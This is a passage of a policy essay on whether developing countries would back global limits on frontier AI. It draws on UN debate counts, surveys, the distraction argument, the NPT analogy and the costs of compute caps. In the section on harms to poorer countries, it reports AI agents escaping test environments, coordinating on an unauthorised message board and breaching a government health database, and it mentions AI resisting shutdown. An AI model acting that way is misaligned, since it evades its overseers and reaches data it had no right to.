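Giving Southern NGOs more power may only shift it from organisations in Northern capitals to organisations in Southern ones, rather than to the people the campaigns are meant to help. Jubilee Afrika's secretariat had about ten people, mostly university graduates, including three jurists and two journalists. In the Arun campaign, NGOs elsewhere in Nepal had weak connections to the valley and did little to check their assumptions about what its people wanted. Pooled aid money is also concentrated among a few recipients. An AI policy institute in Nairobi may have more in common with one in London than with the Kenyans who label data for AI companies.

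The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to Northern NGOs. Fowler, in *NGDOs as international advocates*, notes that most development NGOs have no governing members, only boards that choose their own successors, and asks whom their agreed positions represent. Educated organisers can also have strong ties to a wider movement. Several of Jubilee Afrika's leaders had led student or trade union protests at home and suffered for it.

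Jordan and van Tuijl propose a test that applies to both: an organisation needs a firm relationship with its own political arena before it works in anyone else's. A coalition could ask a prospective partner who its members are, whom it consulted outside the capital and whether it has ever changed a position as a result. It could also offer places in the drafting group to trade unions or farmers' associations, whose leaders answer to their members. These organisations may know little about frontier AI, so the coalition would have to pay for briefings and give leaders time to consult their members.

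## Whether developing countries put access, development and present harms first

Developing countries could care more about access to AI, economic growth and the harms AI already does than about frontier risk, and still support limits. Critics of the Calls often say that these countries have those priorities and therefore don't want limits, but that assumes a limit would make them give up something they value more. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not require Malawi to give up anything, however much its government wants faster internet, whereas a cap on the computing power used to train models might eventually do so.

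### The UN debate of September 2026

About two thirds of the delegations that addressed the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI. Gill's count of 135 countries is the highest. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, gave a figure of 128 out of 194 and said that more delegations had raised AI than climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The next day his spokesperson gave a preliminary figure of "more than 60%". News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) adds that an analysis of the speeches found that 122 countries mentioned AI. The spokesperson also said that nearly three quarters of speakers had raised climate change. That would be about 145, more than any of these counts for AI, so the president's comparison is probably wrong.

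None of the counts separates rich countries from poor ones. But only about 60 UN members are outside the G77, so even by the lowest count, at least 60 or so G77 members must have raised the subject.

Many developing countries wanted a larger part in the AI economy and writing its rules. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She objected equally to their receiving standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that well-governed AI could improve public services, while badly governed AI could deepen inequality, displace workers, expose critical systems and leave countries dependent on others.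 Most of these concerns fit the critics' argument, but the Calls' organisers also warn about the exposure of critical systems.

Outlook India reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked Global South countries to share AI tools they had developed themselves and to use the platforms they already have so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised". His remark about priorities covered the Global South's concerns in general, and the article, not Jaishankar, placed it next to the Norwegian-Finnish Call. It is therefore weak evidence that India thinks frontier risk is drawing attention away from development.

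The previous year's debate had much the same emphasis. According to the summaries in Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, Egypt asked for better access to AI, Congo asked for investment, and Nigeria said AI must stand for "Africa included". The Philippines wanted safeguards against misuse because AI "carries profound risks".

Governments in developing countries want access to AI partly because it could help their economies grow. According to the Straits Times, a World Bank report of August 2026 said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they moved quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund had estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since 4% over ten years is less than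 half a percentage point a year. A finance minister who trusts the World Bank's forecast would expect to lose far more from a badly designed limit on AI than one who trusts the IMF's.

The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing-country governments, is the most direct about putting development first. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and asks for a global governance framework that includes everyone and shares the benefits.

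The claim that developing countries put access, development and present harms first describes fairly well what many of their governments say, but speeches are an imperfect guide to priorities. A country with no AI laboratory has nothing to promise on frontier safety and much to ask for on access, so its minister may talk far more about computing power than about catastrophic risk, even if the minister considers both important.

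The debate offers much less evidence that these countries oppose limits. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and said that failing to regulate them would be unforgivable. The plainest refusal came from the United States, whose White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, on 23 September, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

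Campaigners have also read too much into the same week, but in the other direction. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) said that "dozens of leaders" had called for urgent action against catastrophic risks from uncontrollable systems. The institute's announcement names two national leaders as pressing for stronger controls, Macron and Stubb. Aguirre's own demands include a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Wagner and Briceño wanted AI governed, but neither asked for anything like a halt in the remarks quoted above.

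### The African Union's strategy and the New Delhi declaration

The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Minimising risks is one of its five broad aims, alongside using AI's benefits, building capabilities, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. The strategy's title refers to Africa's "development and prosperity". Fourteen African countries also had national AI strategies by early 2025, according to *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), which introduces a set of essays from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

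These documents support the claim that developing countries put access, development and present harms first, but less strongly than they seem to. A national AI strategy is usually an economic plan, and rich countries' strategies also focus mainly on growth. The African Union's strategy was published two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Ramaphosa's proposals to the BRICS summit suggest that South Africa, at least, has since moved towards limits on AI while still asking for investment.

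The New Delhi summit of February 2026 is a better test, because a developing country hosted it and could shape the agenda. The leaders' declaration has seven themes, or "chakras": human capital, social access, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. It sets up voluntary platforms, including a Trusted AI Commons and a network of scientific institutions. The text puts access and development first and contains no binding limits.

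The summit's declaration satisfied neither the advocates of red lines nor some of the people who care most about development. CircleID's *AI*, a critique of the summit from a Brazilian perspective, criticises the declaration for including nothing on technology transfer, compulsory licences for AI models or the market power of the largest technology companies. The declaration doesn't require anyone to pay for data taken from developing countries, and it never mentions the Global South or developing countries. It also doesn't address the danger that governments will borrow to build data centres during an investment bubble and still owe the debt after the bubble bursts.

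The CircleID essay also objects to the declaration's reliance on "multi-stakeholder" arrangements, in which governments, companies and other groups share the work of governance. It favours putting the UN in charge, because states are at least formally equal there, while companies with billions of dollars of computing power would dominate a voluntary forum. It cites ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, as a warning.

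This critic puts development first and therefore wants more binding rules. The rules would limit companies' market power and use of data rather than the capabilities of their models, and American companies would probably dislike them at least as much as mandatory safety tests.

India's own choices suggest the opposite. On 20 February, on the margins of the summit, it became the twelfth member of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on secure supplies of chips and minerals. A government that hopes to get advanced chips from Washington has a reason to avoid binding global rules that Washington rejects. India may also have concluded that the United States and China would both accept only a voluntary text, so the declaration is uncertain evidence of what India itself wanted. The other signatories could accept or refuse a text about access, but they had no stronger alternative.

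### What Southern civil society asks for

The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, both criticises Northern dominance of AI and asks for prohibitions in its submission to the UN's Global Dialogue. According to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the Alliance argues that a few countries and companies in the North set the agenda, while the South supplies data, labour, energy and raw materials. It objects to "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental systems in countries that lack the rules to stop them. It also asks how the UN selects participants and requests funding to help underrepresented groups attend.

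The alliance also wants governments to agree on definitions of red lines for AI uses that are incompatible with human rights, democracy and the well-being of society. It wants talks on moratoria for systems that pose unacceptable risks, drawing on existing UN guidance on human rights. Whether such a moratorium would cover a frontier model depends on who defines "unacceptable". But even if the term is defined narrowly, the submission shows that people who resent Northern leadership can still support prohibitions.

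Prohibitions may still not be the alliance's first priority. On 3 July 2026, three days before the Dialogue opened, it issued a joint statement with the Global Digital Justice Forum. The Association for Progressive Communications' page presenting the statement, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), lists five main demands, which don't include red lines or moratoria. The groups want an end to "AI extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, investment in publicly owned computing power, and the use of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle from climate law, every country has obligations, but those that caused more of the problem, or can afford more, do more.

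That principle could make limits easier for poorer countries to accept. An AI agreement based on it might require the United States and China to test and restrict their largest models now, while requiring little of Ghana for some years. The burden would also fall on those the statement blames, a handful of American and Chinese corporations that it says control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

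Civil society groups are no more certain to speak for their countries than governments are, and the same doubts about membership and funding apply to them as to the Southern partners in earlier campaigns. Still, their position is evidence that putting present harms first need not lead people to reject prohibitions.

### What surveys of the public can show

Multi-country surveys usually ask whether people trust AI or expect to benefit from it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites several that found more optimism in developing countries. In one, an Ipsos survey of 28 countries from late 2021, 71% of respondents in India agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", compared with 35% in the United States. A 2023 study led by the University of Queensland found higher trust in AI in Brazil,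 China, India and South Africa than in richer countries.

Both surveys recruited people online, so they missed people without internet access, such as farm labourers who have no smartphone. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

The Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries in early 2025 reached a wider range of people because it used face-to-face interviews in countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria. Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. About half of Brazilian adults were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares in the survey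 and similar to those in the United States and Italy. This fits poorly with the view that people in the South are more confident about AI than people in the North.

Pew also found that only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. A ranking of AI dangers by people who have heard little about AI would be unstable, and could easily change after a news story about, for example, a hacked bank.

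Respondents to these questions did not have to choose between cheaper access and stricter limits, or between stopping fraud today and preventing a catastrophe later. Their answers therefore can't confirm that the public puts access, development and present harms first, whatever governments say. Researchers would learn more by describing a specific limit and its possible drawbacks, asking whether the respondent's country should support it, and interviewing people in villages as well as cities.

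*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Some of these risks fit more than one category, since cyberattacks are both a present harm and a frontier danger. The survey doesn't measure the views of voters in Kenya or India, but it suggests that asking people to rank "present" against "future" harms may produce an artificial answer.

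### The argument that talk of extinction is a distraction

People who accept that poor countries face both kinds of danger may still object that talk of extinction takes attention from harms already under way. Singh and Vale made this argument in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, written for the AI Now Institute before ChatGPT existed. They say that agendas set largely in the North determine which problems receive limited research money. In their account, superintelligence attracts this money because it is easy to picture, belongs to recognised academic fields and flatters the engineers who might build it. Dangers in the South attract less because tackling them means confronting how capital and power work between North and South.

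They describe three such dangers:

- Northern militaries use partly autonomous weapons mainly against people in the South, and a UN panel reported that such weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya.
- Automation threatens jobs that companies moved abroad. In call centres, they report, bots were in use less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and almost 25% by early 2021.
- AI increases mining and electronic waste, and much of the waste ends up in poorer countries.

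Singh and Vale go further, arguing that these dangers are equal in magnitude and moral significance to those usually called existential. The loss of call-centre jobs would be serious, but it is hard to accept that it would be as bad as an existential catastrophe. Their point about vulnerability is stronger, because the same shock does more damage where people have no unemployment insurance. A definition of catastrophe that considers only the size of the shock will therefore miss some catastrophes.

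Okolo, who wrote the introduction to the Brookings series, similarly argues that the field of AI safety has focused too much on speculative existential risks and played down present harms. She describes its outlook as distinctly Western. She recommends drawing on West African and Brazilian school examinations to test AI systems, and giving researchers in those regions more funding. Her proposals would broaden safety work, and she treats AI safety organisations such as ILINA as part of the solution.

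A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the complaint more bluntly, calling existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial and, as its title suggests, argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

That answers people who think extinction is too improbable to discuss, but not Singh and Vale, who object to where limited attention goes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses their objection more directly by questioning the causal claims behind it. The distraction argument supposes, for example, that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment in AI, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, proponents of the argument would still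 have to show that more investment leads to less action on present harms. The paper concedes that technology executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from those harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

### Testing the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk affects individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all:

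- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
- 4,800 Americans in June

Some participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while others read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

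Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm didn't fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. People seem to have become somewhat more worried about AI in general.

One result from the second experiment fits the paper's conclusion less well. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found no such effect, but it included only Americans, so it can't rule out that the drop came from the British half of the earlier sample.

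Most participants in the experiments lived in the United States, where frontier AI companies are strongest. The Americans rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Developing countries are therefore not alone in putting present harms first, a point critics of the Calls rarely mention.

Evidence from the United States and Britain may not apply to people in Bangladesh who have read little about AI. The participants also belonged to Prolific, an online panel that pays people to answer questions, and they gave their ratings after reading a handful of headlines rather than after years of news coverage. More importantly, they did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk. A participant could rate both nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends money on one has less to spend on the other.

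This leaves Singh and Vale's version of the argument largely untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds, but they leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction seems most likely in a small government. If a ministry in Lilongwe has one official who understands AI, sending her to a week-long summit on loss of control takes a week away from her work on mobile-money fraud.

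Records of grants before and after 2023, or of how officials in small ministries spend their time, could help show whether that happens often. The summits suggest that any effect on the international agenda was temporary. The first, at Bletchley, focused on frontier risk, but the New Delhi meeting 27 months later was mostly about access.

### Why advanced AI might hurt poorer countries most

Abungu and colleagues dispute the idea that frontier risk is a Northern worry. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, where the other lead author had been a fellow. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level, and in 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They name six ways these systems could do particular damage in the Global South, which they define as excluding China and Singapore. Events in 2025 and 2026 support some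 of the six much better than others.

AI could cause economic decline in the many poor countries that have tried to grow by selling cheap labour to the rest of the world. If it makes labour less valuable, companies may bring call centres and factories home, and the gains will go to countries that own the technology. The evidence so far is mixed. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced about 12,000 job cuts, but its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the cause. The World Bank and IMF forecasts point towards gains, but both depend on investments that many governments haven't made.

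**Armed conflict.** Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most wars in recent decades. Autonomous weapons could reduce military deaths on the side that starts a war. Outside powers already supply drones to both governments and rebels, so poor countries may get autonomous weapons without being able to build them. In Sudan, drones hit Port Sudan, far from the front, in May 2025, after outside powers had been accused of arming both sides. The attack is evidence of how weapons spread, but it is weak evidence of what advanced AI would add, because an ordinary long-range drone doesn't need a frontier model.

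**Repression.** An autocrat could use AI agents to watch dissidents around the clock, and the agents would never refuse an order on grounds of conscience. In many countries, courts, privacy laws and civil society are too weak to stop him. The paper cites surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe, among other places, which is good evidence that governments want such tools. But its examples mostly involve facial recognition and social media monitoring, and they don't show that advanced AI would keep a regime in power longer.

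The paper predicts that AI will deceive people more easily in several developing countries, because trust in AI is high there and schooling is more limited. The general danger of manipulation by AI is now better established. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI models changed political opinions, and that methods which made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. There is less evidence that people in developing countries are especially vulnerable. That claim rests on online surveys of trust and on a literacy figure from the website of a safari company's foundation. Trust reported in a survey may not predict behavior, since a Kenyan who says she trusts AI might still ignore its advice on how to vote.

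**Cultural subordination.** Models learn mostly from Western text and from the judgements of people chosen by a few companies, so their answers may spread Western norms. The models' weakness in African languages and Caribbean creoles, which Marivate pointed out, is consistent with part of this. That weakness could also slow the spread of Western norms, since people are less likely to absorb values from a system that barely works in their language. The paper expresses doubt that further training on local data would help much, because the underlying values would remain. Researchers should be able to test this on the Emirati and other local models now in use.

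**Mass death.** An AI system pursuing goals that its makers didn't intend might resist shutdown, acquire resources and eventually kill very large numbers of people. The evidence offered in 2024 was limited to small-scale signs, such as a system that won a computer game by exploiting glitches. Real incidents now provide better evidence of loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, OpenAI's agents left their test environments in the Hugging Face attack and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Australia's prime minister later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Nobody died in these incidents, and they were very far from a mass killing.

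The channel with the most striking new evidence is thus the one where the risk differs least between rich and poor countries, since human extinction would affect them all. The other five channels concern developing countries more specifically, but much of the recent evidence for them involves older technology, comes from rich countries or has another possible explanation. A less extreme accident would be easier to connect with poverty. For example, a rogue agent would do more lasting harm to a hospital in a country without a computer incident response team, which most low-income countries lack.

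If Abungu and colleagues are even partly right, advanced AI would worsen the unemployment, war and repression that developing countries already suffer, so these countries don't entirely have to choose between addressing present harms and addressing frontier risk. A government that puts development first could therefore want limits on advanced AI. It could also conclude that it needs its own powerful AI as quickly as possible, particularly if it fears that limits would preserve the present hierarchy among countries.

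The paper recommends that governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, address it in national policy and form coalitions to press companies and Western countries to consider its effects on the Global South. It doesn't call for a ban. It expresses doubt that domestic rules would achieve much, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network and because no regulator in the Global South was known to have investigated the use of AI in its own society.

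They may have been too pessimistic about regulators. In July 2024, five months before their paper appeared, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly what it was doing and make it easier to object. The case concerned training data rather than the use of AI, and few developing countries have a market as large as Brazil's.

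## Whether global limits would lock in the lead of those ahead

A government that fears that limits would preserve the present hierarchy among countries can put its case in four steps:

1. A global limit would stop newcomers at a level that the leading countries have already passed.
2. The leaders would keep the systems they have and write the rules.
3. AI capability brings wealth and power.
4. So a global limit would entrench inequality between countries.

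This lock-in argument applies to capability-based prohibitions, which restrict what systems people may build. A ban on a particular use, such as mass surveillance, would deny that use to the leaders as well as to everyone else.

### What the leaders would keep and lose

One published proposal fits the argument's description of the rules fairly well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need official approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its owner could keep it but nobody could repeat the training run. The United States and China would govern the treaty through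 an Executive Council, which might later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". States outside the treaty would face export controls on AI chips.

The rules could be lopsided even without such a council. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI data centres on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI than states without them.

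The leaders would lose something too, because they couldn't train anything above the cap either. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would cede the American lead. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after a little over four years someone training at the cap could match an earlier model that had used a hundred times as much computation.

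But the draft treaty would also restrict research into such methods, since the same savings would bring superintelligence within reach of smaller projects. That restriction would probably do more than the cap to preserve the leaders' advantage, because their scientists would keep what they already know while others have yet to discover it. The leaders would also keep most of the world's chips, so they could run many more copies of the permitted models than poorer countries could.

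### Wealth, power and the gap without limits

The NZ Herald reports that countries with little AI computing power already struggle to do scientific work, help young companies grow and keep talented people. It quotes Vili Lehdonvirta comparing countries with plenty of computing power to oil producers. But Japan and South Korea grew rich on imported oil, so the comparison supports the lock-in argument less than it seems to. A country can also gain from AI it didn't build, or from systems too small for any cap to affect. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) report in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that tools for spotting pests in photographs of crops saved Tanzanian smallholders $100 million. When foreign software for assessing roads failed on Tanzania's dirt roads, the government and a group of researchers labelled local images by hand and trained their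 own software.

Smaller language models are improving as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one open model matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Military and diplomatic power depends more than wealth does on having better systems than one's rivals, so it is safer to claim that capability brings power than that it brings wealth.

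Even if all three premises are true, limits would entrench inequality only if the gap would otherwise narrow, and at present it seems to be widening. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American export controls already hold back the main challenger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. A UN panel warned in July that the rapid spread of AI, which is happening without a global cap, might worsen global inequality, as the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports.

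Anthony and colleagues describe lock-in that can occur without a treaty, when a foreign supplier ties a country into data or infrastructure contracts that are hard to leave. They suggest open software as a partial remedy, but this may conflict with limits on frontier AI, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

A government that is far behind can try to catch up by spending money and training engineers, as China did. But if a treaty forbids it to catch up, it can do so only by renegotiating the treaty, withdrawing from it or violating it.

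### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear diplomats have dealt with this problem since the 1960s, and some AI proposals borrow from their work. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, takes some of its principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits all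 members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their commitment not to acquire them. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only one to have tested a bomb.

Article IV has had mixed results. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps developing countries with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. But after India's first nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries restricted exports of uranium-enrichment technology. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station. In 2008 the same suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with states that don't accept full inspections. India got peaceful nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons, which was hard to explain to countries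 that had joined and forgone weapons.

The disarmament promise has the worst record. The number of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts between themselves. But all five nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. Graham and Shaw (1998), one of whom led the American effort at the 1995 conference, attribute the decision partly to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would damage international security. That was a good reason to keep the treaty, but by making it permanent, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up the threat not to renew it, which was probably their best means of pressing for disarmament.

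### India's case against "nuclear apartheid"

India refused to join the NPT in 1968 and carried out five more nuclear tests in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests a few months later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He objected that the NPT arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots, and that its extension in 1995 made that division permanent while the five recognised nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals. He also asked why deterrence wouldn't work for India if it worked for the West.

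Singh pointed out that many countries without nuclear weapons were protected by an ally's, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He also accused China of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme without penalty. He wrote that India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

He also objected to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. It would have stopped all countries from testing, but only after the five had carried out more than 2,000 tests, so he thought it merely ratified the status quo.

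Singh was largely right that the rules were unequal. It is less clear whether this explains the tests. In a chapter published online by Brookings (2016), Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, traces the tests to long-standing differences over the rules. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal dismissed the principled arguments as a cover, since India had been militarily more secure before the tests than a decade earlier. Oddly, Singh himself ended his attack on the nuclear club by declaring that India was now a nuclear-weapon state. An unequal rule gives a government a respectable reason to break it, even if the government has other motives.

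### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NPT let five countries keep making nuclear weapons while forbidding everyone else to make them. The cap that Scher and colleagues propose would stop the United States and China too. It is therefore more like the test ban, since both apply one rule to everyone after the leaders have already learned a great deal. Singh's complaint about the test ban applies to AI better than his complaint about the NPT does.

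Article IV would be hard to copy for AI. Inspectors can usually tell reactor fuel from bomb material, because a bomb needs uranium enriched to a much higher level. But a general-purpose AI model might help both a health ministry plan vaccinations and a criminal attack a hospital, so a cap might forbid systems that newcomers want for peaceful purposes.

In other respects, latecomers are better placed with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country can rent a foreign model, or download one if the developer has published it, whereas the nearest equivalent for nuclear weapons is an alliance with a nuclear power. An AI lead may also shrink as methods improve, while a bomb still requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

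### What it costs to reach a cap

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of AI computing power, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If it achieves half that rate in practice, a run at the lowest cap takes a billion chip-seconds, or about 278,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025, the run costs about $700,000. With higher-precision arithmetic and 40% efficiency, it costs about $1.7 million.

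| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed for a ten-week run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 165,000 to 410,000 | $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 165 to 410 | $0.7 million to $1.7 million |
| 10²³ | 17 to 41 | $70,000 to $170,000 |

These figures are probably low because they leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of runs above 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which implies that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost millions.

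A cap of 10²⁷ would restrain companies in very few countries. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) measures electrical capacity instead and puts the American share at 67% in 2024. Poleg, using data to August 2026, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computation behind frontier models.

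At 10²⁴, money is no longer much of a barrier, since almost any government could find $2 million. Access to chips matters more. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study by Lehdonvirta and his colleagues that found AI hardware in the public cloud, where customers rent computing power, in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training. Brazil was the only South American country with any public-cloud AI hardware, and South Africa the only African one. A reasonable estimate is therefore about two dozen countries where the cap would block training that is possible on local rented machines. The true number is probably higher, because the study left out private and university clusters and people can also rent chips abroad. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to computing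 power for training. For them, the cap would mostly forbid something they can't yet do at home.

Lowering the cap to 10²³ FLOP would affect a different kind of organisation, such as university groups. Engineers estimate a training run's computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A Bengali or Swahili model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The higher cap would allow it, with approval, and the lower one would ban it. At the rental prices above, the run would cost about $170,000 to $420,000, which a group of universities in Dhaka or Nairobi might be able to raise.

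Few of these newcomers have trained models of that size. Our World in Data lists at least 16 countries that have produced models above 10²³ FLOP, if Hong Kong counts as part of China. The G77 members among them appear to be Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE, all rich. A cap of 10²³ would thus mostly bar poorer countries from training models they were about to become able to train, as the lock-in argument predicts.

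Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the lower cap would also be harder to enforce, since more people could break it. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a cluster could complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks to six months.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall tenfold in just over two years. Governments that accept a high cap should therefore ask who can lower it and by what vote.

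The rules for counting computation could matter as much as the cap itself. Under the definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an adapted model's total includes all the computation that went into the original. If a treaty used that definition with a cap of 10²⁴ operations, a Kenyan team that spent $5,000 adapting DeepSeek-R1 to Swahili would exceed the cap because of the computation already used to train DeepSeek-R1.

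### A cap that binds the leaders first

*Keep the Future Human*, an earlier proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, sets the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP. In its example, the American government asks companies to stop new training runs above that level if they are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. Companies operating in the United States would also have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory in Nairobi could grow for many years before it reached the cap, so in most developing countries the cap would not hold newcomers below the leaders' level.

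It might well stop India, though. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt Reliance Industries data centre in Gujarat, with an estimated 450,000 Nvidia chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four weeks. Reliance might then have to obey an American request that India's government had no part in making, which is close to the situation Singh complained about.

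A high cap also protects less than a low one. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Someone who shares their fears will regard 10²⁷ as reckless, however fair it is to latecomers. Giving newcomers a higher cap than the leaders wouldn't solve this, since a model's danger doesn't depend on which country trained it. The rules could more easily vary by country in when inspections start and who pays for them.

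### Sharing the benefits

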